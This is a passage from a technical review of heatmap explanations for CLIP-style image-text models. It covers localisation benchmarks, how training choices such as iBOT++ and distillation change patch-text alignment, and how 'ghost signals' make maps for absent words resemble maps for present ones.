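CLIP Surgery covers the outlines best, while Grad-ECLIP scores much higher on the other two measures. The ranking therefore depends on the measure, even for localisation alone. Maps that fill the object evenly do better on mask IoU, and maps with a sharp peak in the right place do better on the point game.

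Comparing CLIP Surgery with MaskCLIP is more useful for the dispute, because neither method is Zhao and colleagues' own. CLIP Surgery did better on all three measures of localisation and on ImageNet insertion, but worse in the deletion tests described earlier, on both ImageNet and COCO. So a change that improved the outlines didn't consistently improve the match with the score. Zhao and colleagues suggest that CLIP Surgery gives nearly the same high value to the whole object, so the first deletion steps don't remove the most important pixels. If they are right, part of the poor deletion result comes from failing to rank pixels within the object, not from highlighting the wrong region.

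The objection about altered architecture also applies in part to Grad-ECLIP, which merges the attention heads. A repaired map is evidence that CLIP's tokens contain information about where a named object is. MaskCLIP provides the most direct evidence because it changes the model least, while value-value attention adds some grouping of its own. But the critics are right that none of these maps establishes that the score depends on the object, since they come from computations that CLIP doesn't perform when it scores a caption.

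### Grounding by object class

Second-order attribution divides the score among pairs of regions and words, without changing the model. Moeller and colleagues used it to measure how well CLIP links words in a caption to objects in the picture. For each object that the caption mentions and that appears only once in the image, they compared the attribution between its name and all the patches with the object's box. The table shows the median percentage of positive attribution that fell inside the box, and the percentage of cases in which the strongest patch was there. The models use ViT-B/16. One is OpenAI's original, and the other is a public reimplementation trained on LAION, an open collection of web images.

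| Model | COCO, share in box | COCO, strongest patch | Flickr30k, share in box | Flickr30k, strongest patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 72.3 | 79.0 | 64.4 | 72.1 |
| OpenAI, fine-tuned | 78.0 | 82.9 | 73.4 | 79.0 |
| LAION | 49.4 | 63.3 | 38.2 | 52.0 |
| LAION, fine-tuned | 71.1 | 83.2 | 54.6 | 61.8 |

For the original OpenAI model on COCO, the strongest patch in the localisation map was inside the annotated box 79.0 per cent of the time, compared with 21.4 per cent for the token-wise similarities of the final tokens. The token-wise maps match objects poorly because they are computed from tokens that aren't used in the score, so the poor match doesn't show that objects don't affect the score.

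Moeller and colleagues also tested whether the attribution depends on which object a word names. They chose COCO images with two different objects, each present once and named in the caption. The attribution was positive between a word and its own object in 97.1 per cent of cases, and negative between a word and the other object in 65.6 per cent. This is better evidence of grounding than a map for one word, but the wrong object didn't count against the match in about a third of cases.

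Results vary widely between classes. In the LAION model, the average share of positive attribution inside the box was 0.92 for sheep and 0.07 for snowboards. Bears and elephants were also near the top, and mobile phones and baseball bats were near the bottom. Moeller and colleagues conclude that the model has gaps in its knowledge of particular objects. Some of the difference may come from object size. A map with the same value everywhere would have a share equal to the box's share of the picture, and a sheep or an elephant usually fills more of a photograph than a phone does. Dividing each result by the size of the box would help separate the two effects.

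Fine-tuning gives stronger evidence that knowledge matters, because the annotated boxes stay the same. Moeller and colleagues trained the models for five more epochs on captioned images from COCO or Flickr30k, with the usual contrastive loss and no boxes. Most classes improved, with the largest gains for horses, benches, giraffes, aeroplanes and clocks. In one picture, the original LAION model gave a surfboard a negative attribution, but the fine-tuned model localised it. The researchers think the model did poorly before fine-tuning because it failed to generalise beyond the kind of data it was trained on. The OpenAI model did much better on the same pictures without fine-tuning, so the choice of training data probably matters more here than the contrastive loss.

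They also categorised the worst cases, about 200 for each of three models, in which less than a fifth of the attribution lay in the box. About half showed scenes such as bathrooms, offices and baseball fields, where the same objects usually appear together. Other cases involved hidden objects, unusual scenes, attributions that spilled just over the edge of the box, and real mistakes. A low share in a familiar scene isn't necessarily an error in the map, because the model may rely on the tennis court to match "tennis racket".

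### Chest X-rays

Medical images are further from CLIP's training data than everyday photographs are, and a highlighted region could influence a diagnosis. Zhao and colleagues applied Grad-ECLIP to an image and its description from MS-CXR, a dataset that links phrases about findings to regions of chest X-rays. They compared the original CLIP with a version fine-tuned on MS-CXR.

The original model matched the words "defined" and "lobe" with the whole lobe of the lung. The fine-tuned model highlighted the abnormal area and matched it with the words "defined opacities largely" (opacities are the pale patches the description refers to). Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. They say the original model represents lungs only in general terms, while the fine-tuned one was trained on X-rays paired with descriptions of where the disease is.

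That explanation is reasonable and agrees with the gains from fine-tuning on COCO, but the evidence is a single example chosen for display. Because the model was fine-tuned on MS-CXR itself, the example is also weak evidence about new patients unless it was kept out of training. A proper comparison would score both models' maps against the annotated regions of many X-rays that neither model had seen, and would test faithfulness separately.

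## How changes in training alter the maps

The repairs to CLIP's attention change how a map is computed from a finished model. Training experiments change the model and keep the mapping method the same, so they can show more directly where poor maps come from. The clearest results concern TIPS and TIPSv2, two families of image-text models from Google DeepMind. In the TIPS family, a large model produced much worse maps than a smaller model trained to imitate it.

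### Two ways to read a patch token

Zero-shot segmentation gives each patch the class name whose text embedding $\mathbf{y}_c$ is most similar to the patch token $\mathbf{p}_j$. It measures patch-text alignment, which a patch-text similarity map depends on. A linear probe instead tests whether patch tokens distinguish the classes at all. To build one, researchers freeze the image encoder and use images with labelled outlines to learn a vector $\mathbf{w}_c$ and an offset $b_c$ for each class. The two predictions are

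$$\text{zero-shot: } \arg\max_c\ \mathbf{p}_j\cdot\mathbf{y}_c \qquad\qquad \text{probe: } \arg\max_c\ (\mathbf{p}_j\cdot\mathbf{w}_c+b_c)$$

The main difference between a localisation map and a probe is that the map uses text embeddings as its class vectors, while the probe learns its own. Suppose all patches on a dog have the token (1, 0, 0, 0) and all patches on grass have (0, 1, 0, 0), while the text embeddings of "dog" and "grass" are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). Every cosine between a patch and a word is then zero, so the localisation maps are zero everywhere, but a probe would still separate dog from grass perfectly.

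CLIP is close to this case. In *TIPSv2*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a CLIP ViT-L for comparison. On ADE20K, a dataset of scenes with labelled outlines, the model had an mIoU of 35.7 with a probe, but a zero-shot mIoU of only 1.2 on the dataset's 150 classes. The patch tokens therefore contained a good deal of information about what was where, but the text embeddings were almost useless for reading it.

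### A student with better maps than its teacher

TIPS was an attempt to improve patch tokens during training. Maninis, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *TIPS*, started from CLIP's loss and made three additions:

1. A captioning model wrote a second caption for every image, and the image encoder got a second class token to match it.
2. The class tokens of small crops had to agree with the class token that a slowly updated copy of the encoder computed from the whole image.
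3. The encoder had to predict that copy's patch tokens at places where its own input was masked.

With a small ViT-B model, these changes raised the probe's mIoU on VOC from 64.4 to 79.0. Replacing the web captions with synthetic ones was enough to raise it to 74.5. In one example, the web caption advertises a 2007 Cadillac Escalade for sale, while the synthetic caption describes a black SUV "parked in front of a building". When a caption mentions the background, representing the background can help the encoder lower the contrastive loss, even though the loss still acts only on class tokens. Replacing the web captions also lowered the score on a nearest-neighbour test of ImageNet classification by 6.9 points, but using both kinds of caption avoided this drop.

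A better probe result did not guarantee a good match with text. Cao and colleagues compared the largest TIPS model, ViT-g, with a ViT-L distilled from it, meaning that the ViT-L learned to reproduce the outputs of the already trained ViT-g. The ViT-L had less than a third as many parameters.

| Zero-shot segmentation, mIoU | ViT-g (teacher) | ViT-L (student) |
|---|---|---|
| Pascal Context, 59 classes | 11.4 | 33.5 |
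| Pascal Context, with background | 10.8 | 30.4 |
| VOC, with background | 19.7 | 30.5 |
| ADE20K, 150 classes | 2.6 | 20.8 |

According to Cao and colleagues, the larger teacher model led on all the other tasks reported for TIPS. Their segmentation test uses the last layer's value vectors, as MaskCLIP does, so the teacher scores low even with a readout that considerably helps the original CLIP.

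SigLIP 2 shows the same pattern, but more weakly. On ADE20K, its mIoU falls from 16.4 for the smallest of three models to 15.6 for the middle one and 13.9 for the largest. On VOC, the three models' scores are within about a point of each other.

### Masking and the starting weights

To separate the effect of distillation from the effect of model size, Cao and colleagues used the same ViT-L architecture for teacher and student. They trained the teacher with the TIPS recipe and then distilled it in several ways.

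| Training of the ViT-L | Masked patches | Image encoder starts from | Pascal Context, 59 classes | ADE20K, 150 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (the teacher) | 75% | random weights | 6.9 | 0.3 |
| Distillation | 75% | random weights | 16.0 | 5.9 |
| Distillation | 50% | random weights | 15.5 | 7.0 |
| Distillation | none | random weights | 31.4 | 20.0 |
| Distillation | none | teacher's weights | 6.4 | 2.4 |

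A ViT-L can therefore have very bad maps or fairly good ones depending on how it was trained, so model size alone does not explain the gap between ViT-g and its student.

Cao and colleagues conclude that the patch loss has to cover all patches, not only the masked ones. That may explain the rise from 6.9 to 16.0, although the teacher's weights were also frozen at that step. It does not explain the larger rise from 16.0 to 31.4, because the loss covered every patch in all the distillation runs. The student's input changed at that step. Lowering the masking ratio from 75 to 50 per cent doubled the number of visible patches but made no real difference on Pascal Context, and the gain came only when no patches were masked. One possible reason is that a student has to predict a masked patch's token from its surroundings, which encourages mixing in content from other patches, whereas it can compute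 a visible patch's token largely from that patch's own pixels.

The text encoder mattered little. When the student used the teacher's text encoder and kept it frozen, it still reached 30.1 on Pascal Context. The same text embeddings therefore matched the student's patches well but the teacher's badly, so the problem must have been on the image side.

A student can learn good alignment by copying a teacher that lacks it. One plausible explanation is that the patch loss doesn't compare the two models' tokens directly. A small network called a projection head first turns each token into a set of shares over learned categories, and the loss compares the shares. The student can reproduce the teacher's shares with tokens that point in different directions from the teacher's, while its own contrastive loss relates its image encoder to text. The ablation doesn't test this explanation.

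The run that started from the teacher's weights showed none of the gain. Cao and colleagues infer that a student must "break away" from the solution that pretraining found. A simpler explanation is that this student began as a copy of its teacher and received the same unmasked images, so it already produced the patch tokens it was supposed to learn. The patch loss therefore did little to change it. The result doesn't show that pretrained weights would block improvement under a different loss.

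### Applying the patch loss to visible patches

Distillation needs a finished teacher, so Cao and colleagues looked for a change that would work in pretraining. The masked loss in TIPS comes from an earlier method called iBOT. With $f_s$ and $f_t$ for the student and teacher encoders, and $h_s$ and $h_t$ for their projection heads, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{iBOT}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\; h_t\big(f_t(I)_i\big)^{\mathsf T}\log h_s\big(f_s(I_{\text{mask}})_i\big)$$

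The teacher sees the whole image $I$, and the student sees the masked version $I_{\text{mask}}$. The factor $m_i$ is 1 for a masked patch and 0 for a visible one. The replacement, iBOT++, removes $m_i$, so the sum includes every patch.

A 224 by 224 pixel image with 14-pixel patches has 256 patches. With three quarters of them masked, iBOT compares the 192 masked student tokens with the teacher's and leaves out the 64 visible ones. Suppose the teacher's shares for a visible patch are 0.8 and 0.2, and the student's are 0.5 and 0.5. The patch adds nothing to the loss under iBOT but adds 0.69 under iBOT++, compared with 0.50 if the student had matched the teacher exactly. A visible token in iBOT only has to help reconstruct its masked neighbours. Cao and colleagues found that its agreement with the teacher stayed poor throughout training, but improved with iBOT++.

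For TIPS ViT-g, the change raised zero-shot mIoU from 13.4 to 26.2 on Pascal Context with the background class, from 29.1 to 37.2 on VOC with the background class, and from 3.5 to 17.6 on the 150 classes of ADE20K. The baseline scores differ from those of ViT-g above, probably because Cao and colleagues retrained TIPS with a smaller batch and finer position embeddings. TIPSv2 also uses more detailed captions and a more efficient way of updating the teacher, but these added only another 1.5 points on ADE20K. Switching from iBOT to iBOT++ barely changed the probe's mIoU on VOC, which went from 82.8 to 82.5.

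Alignment and probe results differ in the same way when each loss is added to plain CLIP. The models below are ViT-L and use the same training data.

| Training | Probe, ADE20K | Zero-shot, Pascal Context with background |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 35.7 | 4.3 |
| CLIP with iBOT | 41.3 | 8.0 |
| CLIP with iBOT++ | 42.8 | 22.9 |

iBOT accounted for most of the probe's improvement, and iBOT++ for most of the improvement in alignment. Predicting masked patches evidently makes the tokens more informative about their surroundings but does little to align them with text.

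Masking was necessary in pretraining, although it had harmed distillation. With iBOT++ and a ViT-L, zero-shot mIoU on ADE20K was 13.6 with three quarters of the patches masked, 2.4 with half masked and 1.0 with none. Cao and colleagues explain that a finished teacher already has the local information the student needs, whereas in pretraining the teacher is only a running average of the student. If both receive the same unmasked image, their outputs can match without either model having learned anything useful about it. Most of the difference between masking ratios would not have shown up in the probe, whose mIoU on VOC was 82.5 with half of the patches masked and 82.6 with three quarters.

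iBOT++ also didn't remove the advantage of distillation. The TIPSv2 ViT-g reaches 17.8 on ADE20K and the ViT-L distilled from it reaches 24.7, while a probe on VOC gives 85.1 for both. The researchers who developed iBOT++ ran all these comparisons, and they measured segmentation rather than faithfulness, so the results don't show whether TIPSv2's scores depend more on the named objects than CLIP's do.

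### Better spatial information without a better match to text

Some training methods aim at spatial information and give up the link with text. In locality alignment, Covert, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Locality Alignment Improves Vision-Language Models*, continue training a finished image encoder such as CLIP's. The original encoder $f$ serves as a frozen teacher, $g$ is the copy being trained, and $d$ is a small decoder. For a random mask $m$, the loss is

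$$\mathcal{L} = \big\lVert\, d\big(m(g(I))\big) - f\big(m(I)\big)\,\big\rVert^2$$

It matters where the mask is applied. The teacher receives an image with patches missing, while the copy receives the whole image and loses the corresponding tokens only at its output. Suppose the mask hides the water in the photograph of a bird on a lake. The decoder then has only the bird's tokens, and it must predict what the teacher would produce from the bird alone. If those tokens also contained information about the water, the prediction would be harder. The loss therefore discourages tokens from carrying information about other places. It also relies on the teacher giving sensible outputs for masked images, which many encoders were not trained on.

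Covert and colleagues tested the tokens with a trained two-layer transformer that predicted which classes were present in each patch of COCO images. For CLIP ViT-B, average recall over classes rose from 44.6 to 46.3 per cent. In the same kind of test for whole images, the score rose from 52.6 to 54.6. But the new encoder lost CLIP's ability to classify images from text, because its tokens no longer lie in the same space as CLIP's text embeddings. A plain patch-text map would therefore probably look worse, even though the tokens distinguish places better.

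An older method, CLIPSelf, preserves CLIP's link with text and is meant for zero-shot segmentation. In the same test its recall was 36.2 per cent, well below the original CLIP's. Covert and colleagues attribute this to CLIPSelf's averaging of tokens within a crop. When they used averaging in their own method, the result also fell below CLIP's.

Connecting the encoder to a language model through the usual small adapter slightly hurt performance. Using the trained decoder as the adapter instead improved results on most benchmarks, including tests of locating objects. The location information was therefore usable, but only by a component trained to extract it.

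The evidence for LeVLJEPA, the model trained without mismatched pairs, also comes from a probe rather than from maps. Using a linear probe on frozen patch tokens, Kuhn and colleagues measured an mIoU on ADE20K of 23.2 for LeVLJEPA, 20.9 for CLIP's loss and 19.2 for SigLIP's. The order was reversed for zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, which was 42.5 per cent for LeVLJEPA, 47.3 for CLIP's loss and 50.8 for SigLIP's. The main experiments don't compare patches with words, so they don't show whether LeVLJEPA would produce better text maps, and its weaker zero-shot classification is a reason not to assume that it would.

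### Adding the link to text afterwards

If the spatial information is already in the tokens, a fairly small addition should be able to connect it with words. T-REN, by Khosla and colleagues, does this with labelled regions. It keeps an image encoder frozen and adds a network that pools patch tokens into region tokens and matches them with region names. The encoder is DINOv3, which was trained on images without text, used together with a text component called dino.txt. The new network increases the parameter count by 3.7 per cent.

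Zero-shot mIoU rose from 24.7 to 30.6 on ADE20K and from 36.9 to 52.7 on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. The ablation tests the two parts separately:

| Trained part | ADE20K | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 24.7 | 36.9 |
| Matching patches with names | 25.4 | 44.7 |
| Pooling patches into regions | 19.5 | 21.1 |
| Both | 30.6 | 52.7 |

Using good regions without any other change made the results worse. Khosla and colleagues explain that the original text-aligned patch features often don't follow object boundaries, so features pooled over a precise region still match the region's name poorly.

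T-REN's additional training used region labels from five datasets with more than 4,600 category names, so its better maps are not evidence about what image-text training teaches. It also did better than its backbone on five ADE20K categories that were absent from those labels, so the gain isn't limited to memorised names, though five categories are few. T-REN leaves the encoder's representation of the whole image unchanged, so its image classification and caption retrieval results are identical to its backbone's, even though its maps are clearly better.

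Ordinary captions can also supply the link. In *TDDN*, Patnala, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) combined frozen DINOv3 features with features from an image-generating model, and trained small attention and projection layers on about 590,000 captioned images. The resulting model scored 18.1 on ADE20K, compared with 5.2 for CLIP ViT-L/14, which was trained on hundreds of times as many pairs. Half of TDDN's image embedding is the average of its patch tokens, so the contrastive loss also acts directly on those tokens. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from this pooling and how much from the frozen encoders.

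Patch-text alignment also determines which tools researchers can use on a model. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) introduces GRACE, which breaks an image's class token down into named concepts. GRACE can't be applied directly to CLIP's patches because they aren't aligned with text. When the researchers trained GRACE on TIPSv2's class tokens and then applied it to the patch tokens, it located concepts in ADE20K better than an earlier method (an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.482, against 0.399). This suggests that TIPSv2's patch tokens and class tokens share much of their structure.

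### What a poor map says about missing features

The large TIPS model shows that a model can produce poor maps even when it has learned what objects look like. Its zero-shot mIoU on ADE20K was 2.6, so its map for a given object would usually be of little use. But a probe on its patch tokens reached between 47 and 50 on the same dataset, depending on the version, compared with 39.0 for CLIP ViT-L. Its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was also higher, at about 80 per cent compared with CLIP's 75.5.

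A poor map is therefore weak evidence that a feature is missing. The patch tokens may contain the feature in a form that text embeddings don't match. The feature may also be clearer in an earlier layer. Cao and colleagues cite a finding that in Perception Encoder, another contrastive model, the last layers often serve the global comparison with text instead of preserving local content.

The probe results need similar care, because a probe trained on labelled outlines can find information that the model's own score never uses. Stronger evidence that a model lacks a feature for birds, for example, would require probes to fail at several layers and scores to stay the same when only the bird is replaced.

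## Maps for words that name nothing in the image

A map for "dog" that covers the dog is weak evidence about the word if the map for "cat" covers the dog too. *Disentangling Hallucinations*, a 2026 paper by Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues, compares maps for right and wrong class names with the outline of the object in the picture. With gradient-weighted attention, maps for the right name matched the outline only slightly better than maps for a wrong one. The mIoU was 48.7 for the right name and 44.9 for a wrong one on CLIP, and 37.7 and 36.7 on SigLIP.

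A map for a prompt that doesn't fit the image can also mark objects that match part of the prompt. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni, 2025) drew Grad-CAM maps from CLIP ViT-L/14 for a picture containing a red square and a green circle. The map for "a green circle" marked the circle, while the map for "a green square", which wasn't in the picture, marked both shapes. The circle matches that prompt's colour and the square matches its shape, though this is only one picture.

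### How one word's map leaks into another's

Bilgiç and colleagues explain such maps by the geometry of the text embeddings. Let $\mathbf{y}_A$ be the embedding of a word for something in the picture and $\mathbf{y}_B$ that of an absent word, both of length 1, with cosine $c$. The second embedding splits into a part along the first and a remainder at right angles to it:

$$\mathbf{y}_B = c\,\mathbf{y}_A + \mathbf{r}, \qquad \mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{y}_A = 0, \qquad \lVert\mathbf{r}\rVert = \sqrt{1-c^2}$$

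If the map $V$ is linear in the text embedding, the map for the absent word splits in the same way:

$$V(\mathbf{y}_B) = c\,V(\mathbf{y}_A) + V(\mathbf{r})$$

The first term, which Bilgiç and colleagues call the "ghost signal", is a fainter copy of the map for the word that fits the image. When the image contains several objects, the ghost signal is a weighted sum of their maps. This would be consistent with the two half-matching shapes in the map for "a green square".

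The plain patch-text similarity map, before normalisation, is exactly linear in the text embedding, because each value is the dot product of a patch token and that embedding. The image-text score is also a dot product, so its derivatives are linear in the text embedding too. LeGrad, in the form the paper gives, averages these derivatives, so it is also exactly linear. Grad-CAM is linear up to its last step, which sets negative values to zero. The proof leaves out this step. Gradient-weighted attention removes negative values in every layer, so the formula is only an approximation for it.

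Min-max normalisation is also nonlinear and makes the problem worse, because a ghost at a tenth of the original strength can appear at full brightness if the rest of the map is flat.

In the earlier example, each cosine for "cat" was half the cosine for "dog" plus 0.105. If the two text embeddings have a cosine of 0.5, the ghost is half the cosine for "dog" and the remainder is 0.105 on every patch, so nothing specific to "cat" distinguishes one patch from another. The figures would also fit a cosine of 0.6, but the remainder would then be 0.079 on the dog's head and 0.084 on the grass, so the part specific to "cat" would be slightly weaker on the dog.

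The remainder can also cancel the ghost completely. Suppose the embedding of "dog" is (1, 0), that of "cat" is (0.6, 0.8), and a patch token is (0.4, −0.3). The token's product with "dog" is 0.4, but its product with "cat" is 0.24 − 0.24 = 0, even though the two words have a cosine of 0.6. The formula holds for any two vectors, so it isn't enough by itself to show that the map for an absent word will resemble the map for a present one. The resemblance also depends on the patch tokens.

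The paper's statement that the cosine "directly controlled" the error is too strong. The correlation between the cosine and the amount of heat for an absent word was only 0.22 for LeGrad, 0.35 for Grad-CAM and 0.18 for gradient-weighted attention. A straight-line fit would therefore explain between 3 and 12 per cent of the variation in heat.

### Why unrelated words have similar embeddings

Bilgiç and colleagues computed the cosine for all 499,500 pairs of the 1,000 ImageNet class names. The mean was 0.5925, the median 0.6082 and the minimum 0.0967, so no two names had orthogonal vectors. The maximum was 1.0000, presumably because a few classes share a name.

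Most of these pairs are barely related, so shared meaning is unlikely to explain a mean of nearly 0.6. Goodge, Hooi and Ng (2024), in *When Text and Images Don't Mix*, put ten everyday class names into the sentence "This is a photo of a ..." and compared them with ImageNet names in the same sentence. The average cosines peaked at about 0.75, compared with about 0.25 for the cosines between the same ten names and photographs of the things they named. The shared sentence probably raised the text-to-text figure, but the gap is large.

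A common centre would account for much of this. Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, found that CLIP's text embeddings, before normalisation, surround a point well away from the origin. That point is 1.03 times as far from the origin as a typical embedding is from the point. If two captions differ from the centre in unrelated ways, their cosine should therefore be roughly

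$$\frac{1.03^2}{1+1.03^2} \approx 0.51$$

The level of similarity varies with the model and the texts. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) reports an average similarity of only about 0.3 within each modality for COCO images and captions, and that subtracting the mean brings it to zero. *Hide and Seek* (2026) also treats a text embedding as a common centre plus an offset for the concept, and subtracts an estimate of the centre before searching for matching images.

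There may be two reasons why a map highlights a region for a word that names nothing in the image. "Cat" and "dog" may share directions because both are furry animals, but even unrelated words such as "teapot" and "dog" share the direction that all texts have in common.

### Removing the shared directions

*Disentangling Hallucinations* addresses this problem with orthogonal semantic projection (OSP), which modifies the query before the map is drawn, without changing the model.

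1. List words that might interfere with the query. In the main version, the language model Gemini 3 Flash supplies 40 per class: 15 things that look similar, 15 that often appear in the same photographs, and 10 broader or narrower terms.
2. Drop any word whose embedding is too close to the query, since removing a synonym would delete the query itself.
3. Find the distractor that best matches what is left of the query, and add it to the selected set.
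4. Subtract from the original query everything that the selected distractors can reproduce.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a set number of times, then rescale the result to length 1.

With the selected distractors as the columns of a matrix $D$, the result before rescaling is

$$\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{y} - D\,(D^{\mathsf T}D)^{-1}D^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{y}$$

In the example with a cosine of 0.5, removing "dog" from "cat" gives a map with 0.121 on all four patches. Removing "cat" from "dog" gives 0.165 on the head, 0.156 on the body, 0.121 on the grass and 0.130 on the sky. The dog still stands out in the map for "dog" but no longer in the map for "cat". This is the ideal case, because the remainder for "cat" is the same on every patch.

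Bilgiç and colleagues tested the method on 4,276 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects. The table gives percentages before and after OSP with the Gemini list. AttentionCAM is gradient-weighted attention restricted to the last layer.

| Map and model | mIoU, right word | mIoU, wrong word | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeGrad, CLIP | 58.7 → 61.3 | 40.9 → 40.7 | 79.6 → 80.6 |
| LeGrad, SigLIP | 49.5 → 51.2 | 37.3 → 34.7 | 74.4 → 74.7 |
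| Gradient-weighted attention, CLIP | 48.7 → 51.3 | 44.9 → 43.0 | 77.6 → 80.1 |
| Gradient-weighted attention, SigLIP | 37.7 → 39.6 | 36.7 → 38.5 | 55.5 → 62.6 |
| AttentionCAM, CLIP | 40.1 → 48.0 | 33.3 → 36.6 | 52.7 → 67.7 |
| AttentionCAM, SigLIP | 50.0 → 52.1 | 40.0 → 38.5 | 80.5 → 83.5 |
| Grad-CAM, CLIP | 44.7 → 51.4 | 33.8 → 34.2 | 65.4 → 71.8 |
| Grad-CAM, SigLIP | 38.7 → 43.3 | 34.8 → 37.2 | 67.1 → 73.0 |

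The overlap for the right word rose in all eight rows. The overlap for the wrong word, which the method is meant to reduce, fell in four rows and rose in four. The method therefore mainly improved the map for the right word.

The AUROC compares both maps at once. It is the percentage chance that, in the right word's map, a random pixel on the object has a higher value than a random pixel drawn from the background of that map or from anywhere in the wrong word's map. AttentionCAM on CLIP scored 52.7, close to the 50 that random values would give. The AUROC can rise because the right word's map improves, the wrong word's map weakens, or both, so a higher score doesn't establish that the wrong word's map has weakened.

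Tuning may also account for some of the mIoU gains. For each map and model, Bilgiç and colleagues used 20 sample images to choose the number of distractors, the limit on similarity and the threshold that turns the map into a mask. The average score without OSP is the same for the Gemini list as for one from another language model, even though the tuned thresholds differ, so the team evidently didn't apply the same tuned thresholds to the original maps. AUROC is the safer comparison because it needs no threshold.

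The choice of distractors matters too. On CLIP, using the other ImageNet class names as distractors raised AttentionCAM's AUROC to 75.2 but lowered LeGrad's mIoU for the right word from 58.7 to 55.3. With the Gemini list, LeGrad worked better with five distractors than with eighty. On CLIP ViT-L/14, LLaVA-1.5's image encoder, LeGrad's AUROC rose only from 73.7 to 73.9.

### What people could read from the maps

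Bilgiç and colleagues also asked 200 people from 21 countries to interpret the maps. They took 50 photographs from VOC and COCO, each with at least two different objects, and for each photograph chose two words for objects in the picture and one for something absent. They applied five methods to each pair of photograph and word, with and without OSP, which gave 1,500 heatmaps. The fifth method was for Stable Diffusion 2, an image-generating model.

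Each participant saw 30 of these maps and one easy map as an attention check, without knowing the prompts. They answered which class they thought the model was focusing on, choosing between the two objects and "None of them". They rated their confidence from 1 to 5, then learned the answer and rated how well the map conveyed it. Four people judged each map.

Accuracy, confidence and the final rating were all higher with OSP, but the choice of map method had a larger effect on readers' accuracy. In the analysis of variance for accuracy, $F(1,1950)=149.8$ for OSP and $F(4,1950)=87.1$ for the choice of method, both with $p<0.001$. These values correspond to about 7 per cent of the variation left over by the other factors for OSP, and about 15 per cent for the choice of method.

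The study's conditions favoured the method because the distractor lists contained only the two pictured objects and the absent one. For a photograph of a horse and a dog, the method could therefore remove "horse" and "dog" directly when drawing the "sheep" map. A person looking at the photograph could choose those words by hand, but an automatic system would first have to identify the objects. The study also measured whether people could guess the prompt from the map, which tests localisation rather than faithfulness.

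### Whether the purified query is still the word

The cosine between the purified query and the original word equals the length of what remains after the distractors are removed, before rescaling. Removing one distractor that has a cosine of 0.5925 with the word gives a purified query with a cosine of 0.81 to the word. For LeGrad on CLIP, the tuned settings were 27 distractors and a similarity limit of 0.6. If the word and all 27 distractors had a cosine of 0.6 with one another, the purified query would have a cosine of 0.64 with the word, or an angle of about 50 degrees.

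That is hard to reconcile with the paper's argument that OSP moves the query only slightly, which the paper uses to justify the linear approximation for gradient-weighted attention. In this simplified case, most of what OSP removes is the direction that all the words share. Subtracting the average text embedding might therefore give much of the same benefit without a list of distractors, and would be a useful baseline.

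OSP purifies a "dog" query by removing some of "animal", "wolf", "leash" and "poodle" from it. The purified query may be good for finding dogs, but CLIP computes its score with the original embedding, including the removed parts. If a photograph of a dog scores fairly high for "cat" because of the fur, a "cat" map that marks the fur is faithful to the model. Removing the direction that "cat" shares with "dog" would hide the reason for the score.

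CLIP's scores contain this kind of leak. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) tests CLIP with words for parts, such as a bird's beak or a building's columns. It compares images of a class where the part is visible, images of the same class where it isn't visible, and images of another class that never has it.

| Dataset | Part visible | Same class, part not visible | Other class |
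|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI (buildings) | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 |
| CUB (birds) | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 |

The score hardly changed when the part was present, but it dropped for images of the other class. Images without the part had a higher average score than images with it in 40 to 50 per cent of the random samples, and chance would be 50 per cent. The score for a part's name evidently depends mostly on whether the image shows the kind of thing that has such parts. Parts are a hard case because they are often small, so the result may be less extreme for whole objects.

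### The map for an empty string

CLIP Surgery, the method introduced in *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, includes a simpler correction for the scattered bright spots that appear in CLIP's maps at places unrelated to the label. Replacing the label with an empty string produced much the same spots. Since an empty string names nothing, the spots can't be evidence for the label.

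They conclude that the spots come from features common to all classes, which is the reason for CLIP Surgery's final subtraction. Let $m_{j,c}$ be the similarity of patch $j$ and class $c$, with $N$ classes in the list. The corrected value is

$$m'_{j,c} = m_{j,c} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} w_k\,m_{j,k}$$

The weights $w_k$ average 1 and are higher for classes that match the whole image well. In practice they are nearly equal. With the scale the developers chose, a class whose cosine similarity is 0.05 higher than another's gets only about 10 per cent more weight.

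Applied with equal weights to the earlier table of "dog", "grass", "a" and "cat", the subtraction leaves these values:

| Word | Head | Body | Grass | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.026 | 0.023 | −0.008 | 0.004 |
| "cat" (absent) | 0.001 | 0.003 | −0.008 | −0.001 |

The highest value for "cat" is now about a tenth of the highest for "dog". But min-max normalising each map, as CLIP Surgery does, returns the "cat" map to 0.88 on the head, 1 on the body, 0 on the grass and 0.63 on the sky.

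The subtraction takes the same amount off every class's score at a given patch, so it can't change which class the patch matches best, but it does change how patches compare with each other. On Pascal Context, it raised the mIoU of CLIP Surgery's maps from 43.47 to 46.28.

The common part also affects scores for whole images. Applying the subtraction to the class token raised average precision at recognising several labels per image from 47.09 to 52.61 on Pascal Context, and from 35.58 to 47.19 on a set of Flickr photographs. Goodge and colleagues found a related bias when they used CLIP to detect images outside a known set of classes. Images that were highly similar to texts in general scored too high for the known classes, and correcting for this improved detection.

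With a single prompt, there are no other classes to average over, so CLIP Surgery subtracts the map for an empty string, which the text encoder receives as a start marker followed directly by an end marker. The advantage is that the "dog" map no longer depends on a list of other words. However, the empty string has its own embedding, which may not lie exactly at the centre of all text embeddings.

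### Wrong and empty prompts as a control

These results suggest a simple control for any heatmap:

1. Keep the photograph and the mapping method fixed, and compute raw maps for the right word, a similar absent word, an unrelated absent word and an empty string.
2. Draw all four on one colour scale, from the lowest to the highest value in the whole set.
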